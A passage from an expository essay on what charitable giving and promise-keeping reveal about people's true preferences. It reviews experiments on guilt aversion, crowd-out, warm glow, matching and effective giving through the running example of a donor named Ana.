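- A sophisticated Joe foresees this and drinks a litre of water beforehand to weaken his craving. He takes the fruit but feels uncomfortable.
- A resolute Joe takes the fruit because that was his plan.

The resolute strategy gets Joe the same healthy lunch without the water, so DesRoches thinks it is the best of the three, at least if Joe can manage it.

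He also explains why Joe's plan has more authority than his appetite at the counter. Suppose Joe will face the choice 100 times. Each time he reaches the counter, he prefers cake today and fruit on the other 99 days. If he always acts on that preference, he ends up with 100 slices of cake, even though he always prefers 100 pieces of fruit to that outcome, including when he is looking at the cake.

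A resolute Joe may still have cake at a wedding. His plan can include some cake, and he can abandon the plan if he stops caring about his health. He can also suspend it when a temptation is strong enough. Following the philosopher David Gauthier, DesRoches says a temptation is strong enough if Joe would give in to it even if that meant giving in to every other temptation of the same strength. The same test could apply to Ana's boiler. If she would accept missing a payment whenever something equally urgent came up, missing June's payment would be consistent with valuing what the charity does. Otherwise, it would be a mistake by her own standards.

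This gives an observer a good reason to look at Ana's whole record instead of one month, but it does not show him which value the record expresses. DesRoches assumes that Joe values his health and then works out which choices express that value. An observer of Ana has to infer the value from her choices, and DesRoches treats discovering people's true preferences as a separate project. He also grants that someone can be resolute without any value commitment, so Ana's steadiness alone does not show that she has one. If she does have one, it may be a commitment to honouring her word, which would make her true preference act-centred.

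### Why people keep promises

Unlike Ana's observer, experimenters can change one part of a promise while holding the rest fixed. In *Promises and Partnership*, Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg (2006) had students play a game in pairs. Player A could end the game at once, with $5 for each player. Otherwise B could take $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. If B rolled, B got $10, and A got $12 unless the die showed a one, in which case A got nothing. A player A who got nothing could not tell whether B had taken the $14 or rolled a one.

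When the players could not communicate, 20 of 45 Bs (44%) chose to roll. When B could first send A a written message, 28 of 42 (67%) did. Player A was also more willing to trust B, leaving the decision to B 74% of the time instead of 56%. The messages were not binding and the players were anonymous, so neither the law nor a reputation outside the laboratory can explain the difference.

Charness and Dufwenberg explain it by guilt at letting someone down, which grows with what the other person expected. Rolling is worth $10 to A on average, because A has a five-in-six chance of $12. Suppose B feels guilt equivalent to losing 60 cents for each dollar of A's disappointment. If B thinks A puts the chance of a roll at 50%, she thinks A expects $5. Taking the money would then bring guilt equivalent to losing $3 and leave her with the equivalent of $11, more than the $10 she gets from rolling. Now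 suppose B promises to roll and thinks this has raised A's estimate to 80%. Because she now thinks A expects $8, her guilt would rise to $4.80 and taking the money would be worth only $9.20, so she keeps her promise.

As this theory predicts, the Bs who thought that A expected them to roll did so more often. But the expectation may not have caused the behaviour, because a person who already intends to be generous may assume that others expect generosity. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Guilt Aversion*, avoided this problem by telling players what their partners had said they expected. Nobody in these games had made a promise, and the partners' expectations had almost no relation to how generously the players behaved.

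Christoph Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the effect of making a promise from the effect of the expectation it creates. Pairs of players exchanged messages before either knew who would make the decision, and they often promised each other to roll. Vanberg then chose one player in each pair at random as the decider and gave half of the deciders a new partner. These deciders knew about the switch and could read the messages their new partner had received from a previous partner, but the new partner didn't know about the switch. A decider could therefore face someone who expected a roll because of another player's promise.

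Deciders who had made a promise and still had their original partner rolled about 73% of the time. Those switched to a new partner rolled about 54% of the time, with no detectable difference between new partners whom someone else had promised a roll and those who had received no promise. Deciders believed that new partners who had been promised a roll expected as much as their original partners had. These partners also stood to lose just as much money, so concern about their loss or disappointment cannot explain the gap. Vanberg concluded that people have a preference for keeping their own promises as such. But the switch also paired deciders with a stranger instead of someone they had chatted with, so a little friendliness may have contributed to the gap.

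54% of these deciders gave up money for a stranger to whom they had promised nothing. So many people who keep a promise would presumably have done the same thing without promising.

In *Promises and Expectations*, Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer (2017) kept the partners together and varied what the recipient could reasonably expect. They did this by changing the reliability of a device that determined whether the promisor would be able to carry out her promise. Among promisors who were able to perform, those who knew that the recipient had good reason to expect it were significantly more generous than those whose recipients had less reason. Ederer and Stremitzer propose that people feel guilty about disappointing an expectation when their own promise supports it. That would also explain why Vanberg's deciders did not respond to expectations that somebody else had raised.

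Later work supports a mixture of motives. In *Promises, Expectations, and Social Cooperation*, Dorothee Mischkowski, Rebecca Stone and Stremitzer (2019) gave people written scenarios and varied both the promise and the expectation. Each had an effect by itself, and expectations mattered more when a promise had created them. However, answers to scenarios are weaker evidence than decisions about real money. *Bare Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg 2010) also found that a ready-made promise was much less effective than messages players wrote themselves. In *Promises and Partner-Switch*, Giovanni Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Stefano Papa (2023) argue that Vanberg's players had made informal agreements, since both spoke before they knew their roles, and that a one-sided promise might work differently. Ana's pledge is one-sided, so Vanberg's result may not apply to it.

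None of these motives is quite a preference about the world. Vanberg's deciders treated their own promises differently from other people's, which makes their preference act-centred. Guilt at disappointing someone seems closer to a concern for results, because the disappointment is an outcome, but someone who simply wanted fewer disappointed people would have cared just as much about the recipients whom others had misled. In Ana's case, the charity is relying on her promise, while the people who sleep under the nets have probably never heard of her. She could keep paying because she would hate to let down the charity's staff, without being concerned for the people who use the nets.

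### Promises to oneself

Ana could have made her pledge only to herself. Marcus Singer's *On Duties to Oneself* (1959) gives a modern version of Hobbes's objection to such promises. Ana could cancel the obligation whenever she liked, so it does not seem to bind her. Singer concluded that there are no duties to oneself in the literal sense.

One reply is that Ana can have the power to release herself without having used it. Janis Schaab (2021), in *On the Supposed Incoherence of Obligations to Oneself*, points out that the objection works only if a person who can release herself from a promise can never break it, and people seem able to break such promises. A smoker who could have called off her promise to quit may instead light a cigarette while still thinking that she owes it to herself not to. Daniel Muñoz (2020), in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, likewise argues that people can release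 themselves without contradiction.

We can also divide a person into earlier and later selves. When Ana promises at thirty to save for her old age, perhaps she owes it to her seventy-year-old self, and only that later self could release her. This explains why the promise might bind her at forty. This explanation works less well for a gift to charity, since it is unclear why Ana at seventy should have a claim on money meant for other people.

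A more deflationary answer is that a promise to oneself is really a resolution. Ana then owes nothing to anyone, but she can still be weak or foolish if she gives up for no good reason. This account keeps most of what people want from such promises. Instead of releasing herself from a promise, Ana would reconsider a resolution, and on Holton's view a person who is merely tempted may have good reason not to reconsider. The account fits giving pledges that people describe as commitments to themselves, although those who announce their pledges also have an audience.

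How easily Ana can be released from a promise affects what an observer can learn from her keeping it. If she promised the charity, she may go on paying after she has stopped caring about malaria, because she can't release herself. If she promised only herself, she could stop in June without wronging anyone. If she seriously considers stopping but decides to go without hot water and keep paying, something about the payment must still matter to her, though it may be her image of herself as someone who sticks to things. If she never considers stopping, the private promise reveals no more about her present wishes than the standing order does.

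## Do donors want the good done, or want to do it themselves?

Suppose that one month the government takes an extra $100 from Ana in tax and passes all of it to her malaria charity. If she gives only so that the charity can buy nets, she can cut her own payment from $500 to $400 without minding, because the charity and her household will each have as much money as before. If she likes to be the one who gives, the tax won't fully replace her own giving, and she will cut her payment by less than $100. Economists call this fall in a person's giving crowd-out, and it has become their main test of why people give.

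### Pure and impure altruism

Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, compare the two models behind the test. Under pure altruism, a donor's utility is U(x, G). It depends on what she spends on herself, x, and on the total that the charity has to spend, G. Call her income w, her gift g and everyone else's gifts H. Then x = w − g and G = H + g, so

x + G = w + H.

In effect, she divides a single pot, w + H, between herself and the charity. A $1 tax passed to the charity takes $1 from w and adds $1 to H. The pot stays the same size, so she wants to divide it as before. Other people's money now covers $1 more of the total she wants the charity to have, so her gift falls by exactly $1, which is called complete crowd-out. This holds only if she was already giving at least $1, because she cannot take money out of the charity.

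In 1989 James Andreoni proposed that donors also get a warm glow from giving. An impure altruist's utility is U(x, G, g), so her gift g counts twice, once as part of the charity's total and again because it is hers. After the tax she could still cut her gift by $1 and leave x and G unchanged, but she would lose some warm glow. If she values warm glow more when she has less of it, she will put back part of the dollar, q, and her gift will fall by 1 − q. For a pure altruist, q is zero.

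In the formula, g can stand for anything that depends on the gift being hers, not only the pleasant feeling that "warm glow" suggests. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues give the example of someone who feels guilty unless she donates a certain percentage of her income. It would also cover Ana's wish to keep her word, or a donor's wish to look generous or to be the one who helps. Crowd-out can therefore show at most that a donor cares about her own part in the giving, not why she cares. It also can't rule out that she cares about the total only because she enjoys knowing that the children have nets, a possibility that researchers have studied with brain scans.

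### One number, several motives

Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues use a particular utility function to show how easily the test can mislead:

U = (1 − α − β) ln x + α ln G + β ln g

Here α is the weight on the charity's total, β is the weight on the donor's own gift, and the rest is the weight on her own spending. The logarithms mean that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Suppose she has $40 and others have given $10. She gives until the last dollar is worth as much to her given away as kept:

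(1 − α − β)/(40 − g) = α/(10 + g) + β/g

The table shows the gifts that solve this equation, and its counterparts for other incomes and other levels of giving, for three donors.

| Her income and others' gifts | Pure altruist (α = .50, β = 0) | Mixed motives (α = .40, β = .10) | Warm glow only (α = 0, β = .80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 and $10 | $15.00 | $16.43 | $32.00 |
| $39 and $11 (a $1 tax goes to the charity) | $14.00 | $15.64 | $31.20 |
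| $40 and $11 (others give $1 more, with no tax) | $14.50 | $16.13 | $32.00 |
| $40 and $60 | $0 | $9.44 | $32.00 |
| $39 and $61 (a $1 tax goes to the charity) | $0 | $9.09 | $31.20 |

When others have given $10, the tax cuts the mixed donor's gift by 79 cents and the warm-glow donor's by 80 cents. The mixed donor gives less mostly because the charity already has the money. The warm-glow donor doesn't care how much the charity has, but she gives away 80% of her income, so she gives 80 cents less when she has a dollar less. A researcher who found crowd-out of 80% could not tell which kind of donor he had observed. Infinitely many other pairs of weights, such as α = .35 and β = .35, would also produce that figure.

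He could tell the two donors apart in two ways. The first is to have others give $1 more without taxing the donor. The mixed donor then gives 31 cents less, while the warm-glow donor gives the same amount as before. The second is to repeat the tax when others have already given $60. The warm-glow donor still cuts her gift by 80 cents, but the mixed donor now cuts hers by only 35 cents. Because the charity is already well funded, another dollar for it matters less to the mixed donor, so warm glow makes up more of her reason for giving.

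This makes crowd-out hard to apply to someone like Ana, whose $500 goes to a charity with many other donors. The mixed donor puts four times as much weight on the charity's total as on her own gift, but if others gave enough, she would hardly change her gift in response to theirs. The logarithm also implies that each additional dollar the charity receives does less for the donor's aims than the one before. If Ana believes that her $500 will protect as many people after a government grant as before it, she has no reason to give less because of the grant, even if she is a pure altruist.

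Her pledge also makes it hard to infer her motives from crowd-out. If the government taxes her $100 and she keeps giving exactly a tenth of what is left, her gift falls by $10. This is crowd-out of 10%, which in the model corresponds to a donor with α = 0 and β = .10. Someone who keeps a percentage pledge exactly will therefore look as if she cares only about her own giving, however much she cares about reducing malaria.

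### Books for children after a fire

Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues measured crowd-out at two levels of giving by others. They worked with a Pennsylvania chapter of the American Red Cross, which helps families after house fires but had no money for children's books. They paired each of 85 undergraduates with a different child, aged one to twelve, whose home had extensive fire damage. A foundation gave a fixed sum for that child's books. The student could add to it from money the experimenters provided, and knew that nobody else would.

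Each student decided how much to give in six situations, and the experimenters carried out one of them at random. In one situation the student had $46 and the foundation gave $4. In another the student had $40 and the foundation gave $10. The total is $50 in both, so a pure altruist would give $6 less in the second. Another pair of situations repeated the comparison with larger foundation gifts. The student had $46 and the foundation gave $28, or the student had $40 and the foundation gave $34. In the remaining two situations, the student had $40 and the foundation gave either $4 or $28.

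The students gave $20.82 on average, about half of what they had. At the low level, each dollar moved from the student to the foundation cut the student's gift by 97 cents, which is statistically indistinguishable from complete crowd-out. At the high level, it cut the gift by 82 cents, which is statistically distinguishable from complete crowd-out. The experimenters point out that if they had stopped after the low level, they would have concluded that the students were pure altruists.

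The fall in crowd-out from 97% to 82% is what impure altruism predicts, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. Each figure has a standard error of nine percentage points, and a test of whether crowd-out fell gives a p-value of 0.07. The evidence is stronger for the case where the foundation gave more and the student's own money stayed at $40. Each extra dollar from the foundation then cut the student's gift by 64 cents when the foundation's giving was low and by about 42 cents when it was high (p = 0.013). A student who cared only about the act of giving would not have responded to the foundation at all.

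When Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues fitted the utility function to all the choices together, they estimated a weight of .594 on the child's total and .021 on the student's own gift. Warm glow therefore made up about 3% of the combined weight. They also estimated weights for each student:

- 37 students (43.5%) were pure altruists.
- 33 (38.8%) had both motives, and most of these put more weight on the child's total.
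- 8 (9%) gave only for the warm glow.

The other seven gave nothing, everything or nearly everything throughout, so their weights could not be estimated from their choices. Each person's two weights had to be estimated from only six decisions, so the division into types is rougher than the average.

This is the best evidence in the crowd-out literature that many donors care about the result, but the setting was unusually favourable because the student could picture one child and her gift decided how many books that child would get. Even with the average weights, a donor with $40 would give entirely for warm glow at the margin once others had given more than about $62. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues expect their estimates to apply better to humanitarian gifts than to gifts to one's old university. Ana's gift is humanitarian, but she gives money she earned, and many strangers give alongside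 her.

### The same money, described differently

Earlier experiments measured crowd-out at one level and mostly found it incomplete. Andreoni's *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (1993) found crowd-out of about 72%, though a later replication by other researchers found it was complete. Bolton and Katok's *The nature of beneficent behavior* used the dictator game. Some participants started with $18 and their recipient with $2, while others started with $15 and their recipient with $5. Pure altruists would have given $3 less in the second case. Participants gave about $2.20 less, so crowd-out was 74%. Bolton and Katok correctly took this as direct evidence against pure altruism, but the worked example shows why the figure doesn't measure how much participants cared about the recipient.

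Eckel, Grossman and Johnston (2005), in *An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis*, used the same amounts with a charity as the recipient, and also varied the explanation. The researchers told some participants only how much money they and the charity had. They told others, who faced identical amounts, that they had begun with $20 and that a tax had taken $2 or $5 of it for the charity. Participants who heard nothing about a tax gave no less when the charity already had $5 than when it had $2, while those who heard about the tax reduced their gifts by the full $3 difference.

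Pure altruists would have cut their gifts equally under both descriptions. Eckel and colleagues infer that their participants gave for the warm glow, and that the taxed ones got it from the tax, as if they had made the gift themselves. Andreoni's model assumes that a tax brings no warm glow, and on that assumption the taxed participants look like pure altruists. An experimenter who had used only one description could have concluded fairly confidently that people give for the warm glow or that they are pure altruists, depending on which description it was.

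Whatever the explanation, these participants' choices changed when only the description did, so they failed one of the tests of a stable preference. No single ranking of the amounts the charity and the donor end up with can explain both sets of choices.

Outside the laboratory, crowd-out is even harder to trace to donors' motives, because a charity that receives a grant may stop asking for money. Andreoni and Payne's *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* followed more than 8,000 charities and found total crowd-out of about 72%, with reduced fundraising accounting for at least 70% of that. Most of the drop in donations is therefore weak evidence about whether donors wanted the good done.

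### Gifts that add nothing

A more direct approach lets people give when their gift cannot increase what the charity receives. In Crumpler and Grossman's *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving*, participants chose a charity from a list of ten, and the experimenter promised to give it $10. Each participant then received $10 and could give any of it to the same charity. The experimenter would reduce this contribution by whatever the participant gave, so the charity would get $10 regardless. In the last session both sums were $15.

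The charity would have received the same amount whether or not participants gave, so a pure altruist would have kept everything. Of the 102 participants who showed that they understood the rules, 57% gave something, and the average gift was about 20% of their money. Those who gave paid to be the ones giving. Because their choice did not affect how much the charity received, the experiment is not evidence that anyone would accept a worse result for other people in order to have a part in it.

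Confusion may explain some gifts, because a participant who misunderstood the rules could err only by giving too much. When Crumpler and Grossman added a short quiz just before the decision, the share who gave fell from 77% to 51%, even among those who passed the later check of understanding. Participants may also have given because they thought the experimenter wanted them to, or to save the experimenter money.

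Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2011), in *An Experimental Investigation of Intrinsic Motivations for Giving*, tested the idea that people were being kind to the experimenter. Participants at the University of Southampton made three decisions about £10, in varying order, knowing that only one would count:

- They could share the money with the experimenters.
- They could give to a charity under Crumpler and Grossman's rules.
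- They could give to a charity in the ordinary way, so that it received whatever they gave.

Participants in Tonin and Vlassopoulos's experiment gave about as much to the experimenters as they did under Crumpler and Grossman's rules, where gifts add nothing to the charity's total. One participant wrote, "I wanted to help the uni save some money". Gifts under those rules may therefore partly reflect a wish to help the experimenters, so they give only an upper limit on warm glow. For a lower limit, Tonin and Vlassopoulos looked at the people who gave under those rules but gave the experimenters nothing, and assumed that everyone else who gave felt at least as much warm glow.

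Among people making their first decision, this put warm glow at 22% to 28% of the £10. Ordinary gifts to charity averaged 48%, leaving 20% to 26% for pure altruism. The subtraction works only if people enjoy a useless gift as much as a useful one. If Ana enjoys giving only because she thinks the nets save lives, she would not enjoy giving under Crumpler and Grossman's rules, and the calculation would count all her pleasure as pure altruism.

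These results are also hard to reconcile with those from the students who gave books. Under Crumpler and Grossman's rules the charity's total is fixed, so a donor with the average weights from the book experiment would keep and give money in the ratio .385 to .021, giving away about 5%. Real participants gave 20%. A few people with a very strong warm glow could raise the average, and kindness to the experimenter could raise it further. Or warm glow may vary a good deal with the cause and the setting. A figure for its strength from one of these experiments therefore can't be assumed to apply to Ana.

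### Matches and rebates

Researchers can also change the price of giving. Suppose Ana's charity matches gifts one for one, so if she gives $50, the charity gets $100. Now suppose the government instead refunds half of every donation. If she gives $100, the charity gets $100 and she gets $50 back. She is $50 poorer either way, so if she cares only about what the charity gets and what she has left, the charity should receive the same total under both schemes.

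Hungerman and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2018), in *Impure Impact Giving*, point out that the refund and the match differ for someone who also cares about the size of her own gift. The refund lets her give $100 for $50. Under the match, a $100 gift still costs her $100, although it does more for the charity. Someone who cared only about her own gift would ignore the match and give the same amount as before, so the charity would receive twice as much.

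Hungerman and Ottoni-Wilhelm tested this with twelve years of donations to a university in Indiana. For 19 months, a member of the class of 1960 matched his or her classmates' gifts one for one. They compared that class with others, allowing for the extra giving that comes with a fiftieth reunion. To study refunds, they used a state tax credit that gave couples back half of the first $400 they donated to Indiana colleges. The more donors respond to the credit, the more of them will stop at exactly $400, where it runs out. People also like round numbers, so the researchers estimated how many couples would have given $400 anyway.

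The university received about 1.2% more when a match lowered the price of getting it a dollar by 1%, but only about 0.2% more when the tax credit lowered the price by the same amount. The gap is evidence against the idea that donors care only about what their gifts achieve. If donors cared only about their own gifts, the figure for the match would have been about 1%, so Hungerman and Ottoni-Wilhelm reject that explanation too, though by a much smaller margin. Their own model combines warm glow with concern for impact. It also allows donors to have a difference-making preference, meaning that they care more about what their own gifts add than about what others give.

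The two figures come from rather different groups, a single class near its fiftieth reunion and couples in Indiana who gave around $400. But the pattern also appears in the laboratory, where Eckel and Grossman (2003) found that charities received between 1.2 and 2 times as much under a match as under an equivalent refund. A simpler explanation could account for much of this. Many people may choose a comfortable amount to give and never work out how the match or refund affects it. They would then seem to care about the size of their own gift even if they didn't.

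### Choices that may never be carried out

None of these tests separates the gift from the decision to give. Chen and Schonger (2022) found a way to do so in *Social preferences or sacred values?*. They wanted to know whether people care about the choice itself, apart from its consequences. They were thinking of Immanuel Kant, who held that one must not lie even to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding.

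Suppose a participant has $10 and chooses to give d. With probability p the experimenters carry out her choice. Otherwise they ignore it and the charity gets a fixed amount, k. If she cares only about consequences, her expected utility is

p × u(10 − d, d) + (1 − p) × u(10 − k, k).

Her choice, d, does not appear in the second term, so the best d is whichever makes u(10 − d, d) largest, whatever p is. In the same way, the chance that a restaurant will be closed should not change what you plan to order there. Chen and Schonger prove that this holds well beyond expected utility. It requires only that she never prefers one gamble to another that gives her at least as good a chance of reaching every level in her own ranking of outcomes.

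Someone who cares only about duty would not respond to p either. If she thinks she ought to give half, she will choose half whatever the odds. The two kinds of concern become visible only in a person who has both. Suppose she values each dollar she keeps at 1, but also gets 2 ln d from choosing to give d, whether or not anyone carries it out. She maximises

p × (10 − d) + 2 ln d,

so she chooses d = 2/p. If her choice is certain to count, she gives $2. If it has an even chance of counting, she gives $4. A generous choice costs her less when she will probably not have to pay for it, while the value of having made it stays the same.

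In a laboratory experiment, participants wrote down how much to give to an aid organisation and sealed their choice in an envelope. A public random draw then decided whether the experimenters opened the envelope or shredded it unread. Participants gave an average of 25% of their money when their choice had a 15 in 16 chance of counting, and 38% when it had a 3 in 16 chance. In an online version with about 900 participants, gifts were 18% when the choice was certain to count and 27% when it had a 1% chance.

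Chen and Schonger also considered whether people were aiming at a fair expected income for the charity. If the charity gets nothing when the envelope is shredded, such people should write down more as the chance of shredding rises. If it gets all the money, they should write down less. Participants wrote down more in both cases. They also spent about as long on decisions that were unlikely to count, so they don't seem to have thought less carefully about them.

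The laboratory result comes from only 71 people and is significant at just the 10% level in the main regression. The online result is statistically stronger, but those participants were dividing 50 cents, and the experimenters could see every choice. Small samples of students, playing once with money they have just received, can show that a motive exists, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common it is among people who give a tenth of their pay.

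It is also unclear whether the motive is duty. A participant who wants to think of herself as generous can do so by writing down a large donation, which is cheaper on average when her envelope will probably be shredded. Chen and Schonger distinguish duty from self-image in principle, but both would produce the same choices here. Tonin and Vlassopoulos favour self-image as the explanation for a related result. Their participants gave less in later decisions than in earlier ones, although only one decision would count. Someone who cares only about the charity should treat each decision as if it were the only one, but someone who wants to feel generous may give less once she has satisfied that wish.

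Both findings affect how to interpret experiments that carry out only one decision, picked at random, including Andreoni and Miller's tests of consistency. If people enjoy making a generous choice whether or not it counts, these experiments overstate their generosity. In the book experiment, each choice had a one in six chance of counting, which should have exaggerated the role of warm glow. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues still found very little of it, so this particular flaw does not explain why their students looked so altruistic.

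When Ana pledged a tenth of her income for years to come, she could feel generous at once, while most of the payments lay in a future in which she might lose her job or change her mind. Someone who likes making generous choices has a reason to pledge, even if she would not give as much when the money was due. Ana's payments are better evidence than her pledge that she cares about more than making a generous choice, because she gives up the money when she makes them.

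## Does giving follow how much good it does?

If Ana wants fewer people to die of malaria, she should switch charities when she learns that another could prevent twice as many deaths with her $500. It is less clear whether she should change how much she gives. She might give more, because each dollar now achieves more, or less, because $250 would now prevent as many deaths as $500 did before. Researchers testing whether donors care about results therefore often fix the amount and observe which charities donors choose.

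### Donors and investors

The effective altruism movement encourages donors to do as much good as they can with their money, thinking like investors looking for the best return. In *Impediments to effective altruism*, Berman, Barasch and colleagues (2018) asked 401 people to imagine either donating or investing $250 through a website known for its accurate ratings. Both groups chose from the same 18 names, in categories such as cancer, food and housing. Each name had a rating between 70 and 100 for the good it did, or the return it paid, per dollar. About 50% of the investors chose the top-rated option, but only 32% of the donors did.

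Half of the investors also missed the best option, although they had little to consider except profit. Some donors were presumably just as careless, so the gap between the groups is more informative than the 68% of donors who passed over the top charity. Distrust of the ratings doesn't explain the gap, since donors agreed slightly more than investors that objective ratings are possible. The gap was just as wide when people had only three options to compare (46% against 64%).

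Another of the studies suggests that many people think donors are entitled to choose this way. Participants read about Mary, who was choosing between two charities. For $100, one could feed five children in Africa for a month, and the other could give one homeless person in her community two hours of job training. When Mary felt attached to local causes, most participants said she should give to the local charity. Most of a separate group who read the same story said the African charity would do more good.

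The money in these studies was mostly imaginary.

### Splitting a gift

In *Warm glow, information, and inefficient charitable giving*, Null (2011) ran an experiment with real money and 205 existing donors, who were members of Kiwanis, Lions and Rotary clubs in California. Each divided $100 between their club and three charities that fight poverty abroad: CARE, Mercy Corps and Oxfam America. They then divided the charities' share among the three under several matching schemes, knowing that one decision by one person at each meeting would be carried out.

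When every charity received the same match, 70% of the members gave to all three. If the charities are equally good, splitting the money does as much good as giving it all to one. But once one charity offers a better match, a donor who is indifferent between them should give it everything. Suppose she has given $20 to each, and the matches change to 50 cents, $1 and $1.50 per dollar. Her gifts attract $60 in matching money if she leaves them alone, but $90 if she gives all $60 to the charity with the best match.

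Only 14 of the 205 members gave everything to their best-matched charity. Another 62 moved part of their gift towards better matches, 44 changed nothing, and 23 moved money towards worse ones. Excluding those who changed nothing, members gave up matching money worth almost a quarter of what they gave.

Null also tested whether members were spreading their gifts to reduce risk, by adding a 20% chance that a charity's match would fail and offering guarantees against that failure. Of the members who had responded to the matches without switching completely, 29 showed signs of risk aversion and 60 did not. Null attributes the behaviour of those 60 to warm glow, but uses the term for whatever risk aversion doesn't explain. These members could also have been loyal to all three charities, or have cared more about where their own dollars went than about the matching dollars, as Hungerman and Ottoni-Wilhelm's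 model allows.

The preference for splitting donations between charities is well established. Chan and Feldman (2025), in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, repeated four earlier studies with 1,403 Americans and found it again. The effect was 0.63 standard deviations in one comparison and 1.18 in another, which is large for psychology.

Null's members could also spend $5 of their gift to learn which charity would get a $3 match while the others got $1.50. The information would have been worth the price for 140 of them, but only 58 bought it. This is weak evidence of indifference, because many had evidently not understood what the information was worth. When Null offered many of them the same deal on an investment for their own profit, 40% of those who stood to gain also turned it down. Better evidence comes from the 24 people who bought the information for themselves but not for the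 charities.

### Mistaken or unmoved?

A donor who picks the less effective charity may not know that it is less effective, or may know and not mind. Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow (2020) separated these explanations in *The many obstacles to effective giving*. They gave 404 Americans six choices between a more and a less effective way to donate. Half said where they would give, and half said which option was more effective. In each half, some participants first read which option does more good and why. The table gives average answers for four of the choices, on a scale from 1 (definitely the less effective option) to 7 (definitely the more effective one).

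| More effective option, and its rival | Would give, no explanation | Would give, after explanation | Thought more effective, no explanation | Thought more effective, after explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High overheads but more good per dollar, or low overheads | 2.03 | 4.80 | 2.31 | 5.65 |
| A foreign health charity, or a local one | 2.33 | 3.88 | 4.33 | 5.66 |
| Several unnamed victims, or one identified victim | 3.91 | 5.17 | 5.97 | 6.07 |
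| More lives on average but less certainty, or fewer lives for sure | 2.23 | 4.07 | 2.84 | 5.12 |

People favored charities with low administrative costs mostly because they mistakenly thought these charities did more good, and many changed their choice once they learned otherwise. When one option was to help an identified victim, most people already knew which option was more effective, but many still preferred to help the one person they could picture. The local charity still appealed to people after an explanation had corrected their beliefs.

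Participants also rated how much they wanted their donations to do the greatest good for the greatest number, and the average rating was 6.06 out of 7. Among those who chose without an explanation, people who wanted this more tended to choose slightly worse (a correlation of −0.19). Among those who had read the explanations, people who wanted this more tended to choose considerably better (0.52). So an observer who saw only the uninformed choices would have badly misjudged some people who did care about results. An explanation that names the better option puts some pressure on people to choose it, though Caviola and colleagues found a similar effect with a less persuasive text.

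A third possibility is that donors don't believe expert advice about which charities are effective. In a further study, participants could give an imaginary $1,000 to any charity in the world. None of the 141 who received no guidance chose one that a panel of experts rated highly effective. Of the 156 who read about the recommendations of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, 63 (40%) did. Only 12 named a highly effective charity as the best but gave elsewhere. The other 81 gave to a less effective charity and named a less effective one as the best. GiveWell may not have convinced them, or, as Caviola and colleagues suggest, people may want to believe that their favourite charities are effective.

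*Evaluation-aversion and obstacles to considering charity impact*, a review of this literature, describes an experiment by Metzger and Günther in which only 22% of participants bought information about what their donation would achieve. The participants who declined hardly changed their giving when they got the information for free. They may not have cared about it, or they may not have trusted it.

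The 181 self-identified effective altruists answered very differently. Caviola and colleagues asked 40 of them, without any guidance, where they would give $1,000, and 34 chose a charity that the experts rated highly effective. The participants had volunteered through the movement's newsletter and Facebook group, and the experts were involved in the movement too, so some of this was agreement among colleagues. Still, some people clearly know which charities have the best evidence behind them and say they would give accordingly. They may do so because they want the world to be better, or because they want to be the ones who improve it most.

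### Wanting to make a difference

Wanting the world to be better is easy to confuse with wanting to contribute more to it oneself (a difference-making preference), because both usually favor the same gift. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) look for cases where the two favor different choices.

In the first case, Abdullah and Jacinta are each passing a pond where a child is drowning, and only one of them can attempt the rescue. Abdullah would do it better, but Jacinta jumps in before he can because she wants to do good. She has put her own part in the rescue ahead of the child's chances, much as Ana would if she preferred providing bed nets herself, with ten deaths, to having the government provide them, with nine.

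Jacinta could avoid this mistake by comparing what happens if she acts with what happens if she doesn't, rather than counting the good she does directly. Jumping in makes things worse by that measure, so she should leave the rescue to Abdullah.

The second case shows that this measure also has a problem. Jon hears of a landslide in a neighbouring town and can join the rescue at almost no cost. If the landslide is severe, his help will save six people and 14 will still die. If it is mild, his help will save two and one will still die. Jon hopes it is severe, because he would then save more people. He should help either way, and he will. He cannot affect how severe the landslide is, and if he could, the extra deaths would count against his contribution. Greaves and colleagues therefore treat his hope as only a limited departure from benevolence, by which they mean wanting things to go better.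 But his hope is plainly not a preference about the world, and nothing he does at the landslide would reveal it.

Duncan (2004), in *A theory of impact philanthropy*, calls donors like Jon, who want personally to make a difference, impact philanthropists. Other people's gifts can make such a donor less satisfied by leaving less for her to do. Duncan writes, in a line that Greaves and colleagues quote, that she "cannot enjoy saving children if the children save themselves". Unlike a donor who merely enjoys giving, she would get no satisfaction from a gift that had no effect. She would therefore pass most of the tests above, and would even pay to find out which charity had the best match.

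### A safe contribution that is worse for the world

When the outcome is uncertain, Ana may choose differently from someone who cares only about the world. Suppose a malaria outbreak is equally likely to strike the north or the south of a country, and would endanger the same number of people in either. If it strikes the north, a hospital there will save ten people whatever Ana does. The south has no hospital. Ana can pay for a mobile clinic, which will save ten more people wherever the outbreak strikes, or a fixed clinic in the south, which will save 22 people if the outbreak strikes there and nobody if it doesn't.

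| People saved in all (by Ana's gift) | Outbreak in the north | Outbreak in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Ana gives nothing | 10 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Mobile clinic | 20 (10) | 10 (10) |
| Southern clinic | 10 (0) | 22 (22) |

If Ana looks at her own contribution, the mobile clinic is the safe choice, because she is guaranteed to save ten people, whereas she might save nobody with the southern clinic. Suppose she is averse to that risk and values her contribution at the square root of the number of people she saves. The mobile clinic is then worth √10, or about 3.16, and the southern clinic is worth half of √22, or about 2.35. She therefore pays for the mobile clinic, and would do so even if the southern clinic could save 38 people.

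With the mobile clinic, there is a 50% chance that ten people survive in total and a 50% chance that 20 do. With the southern clinic, there is a 50% chance that ten survive and a 50% chance that 22 do. The southern clinic stochastically dominates the mobile one, which means that it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given number of survivors and a better chance of reaching some numbers, such as 22.

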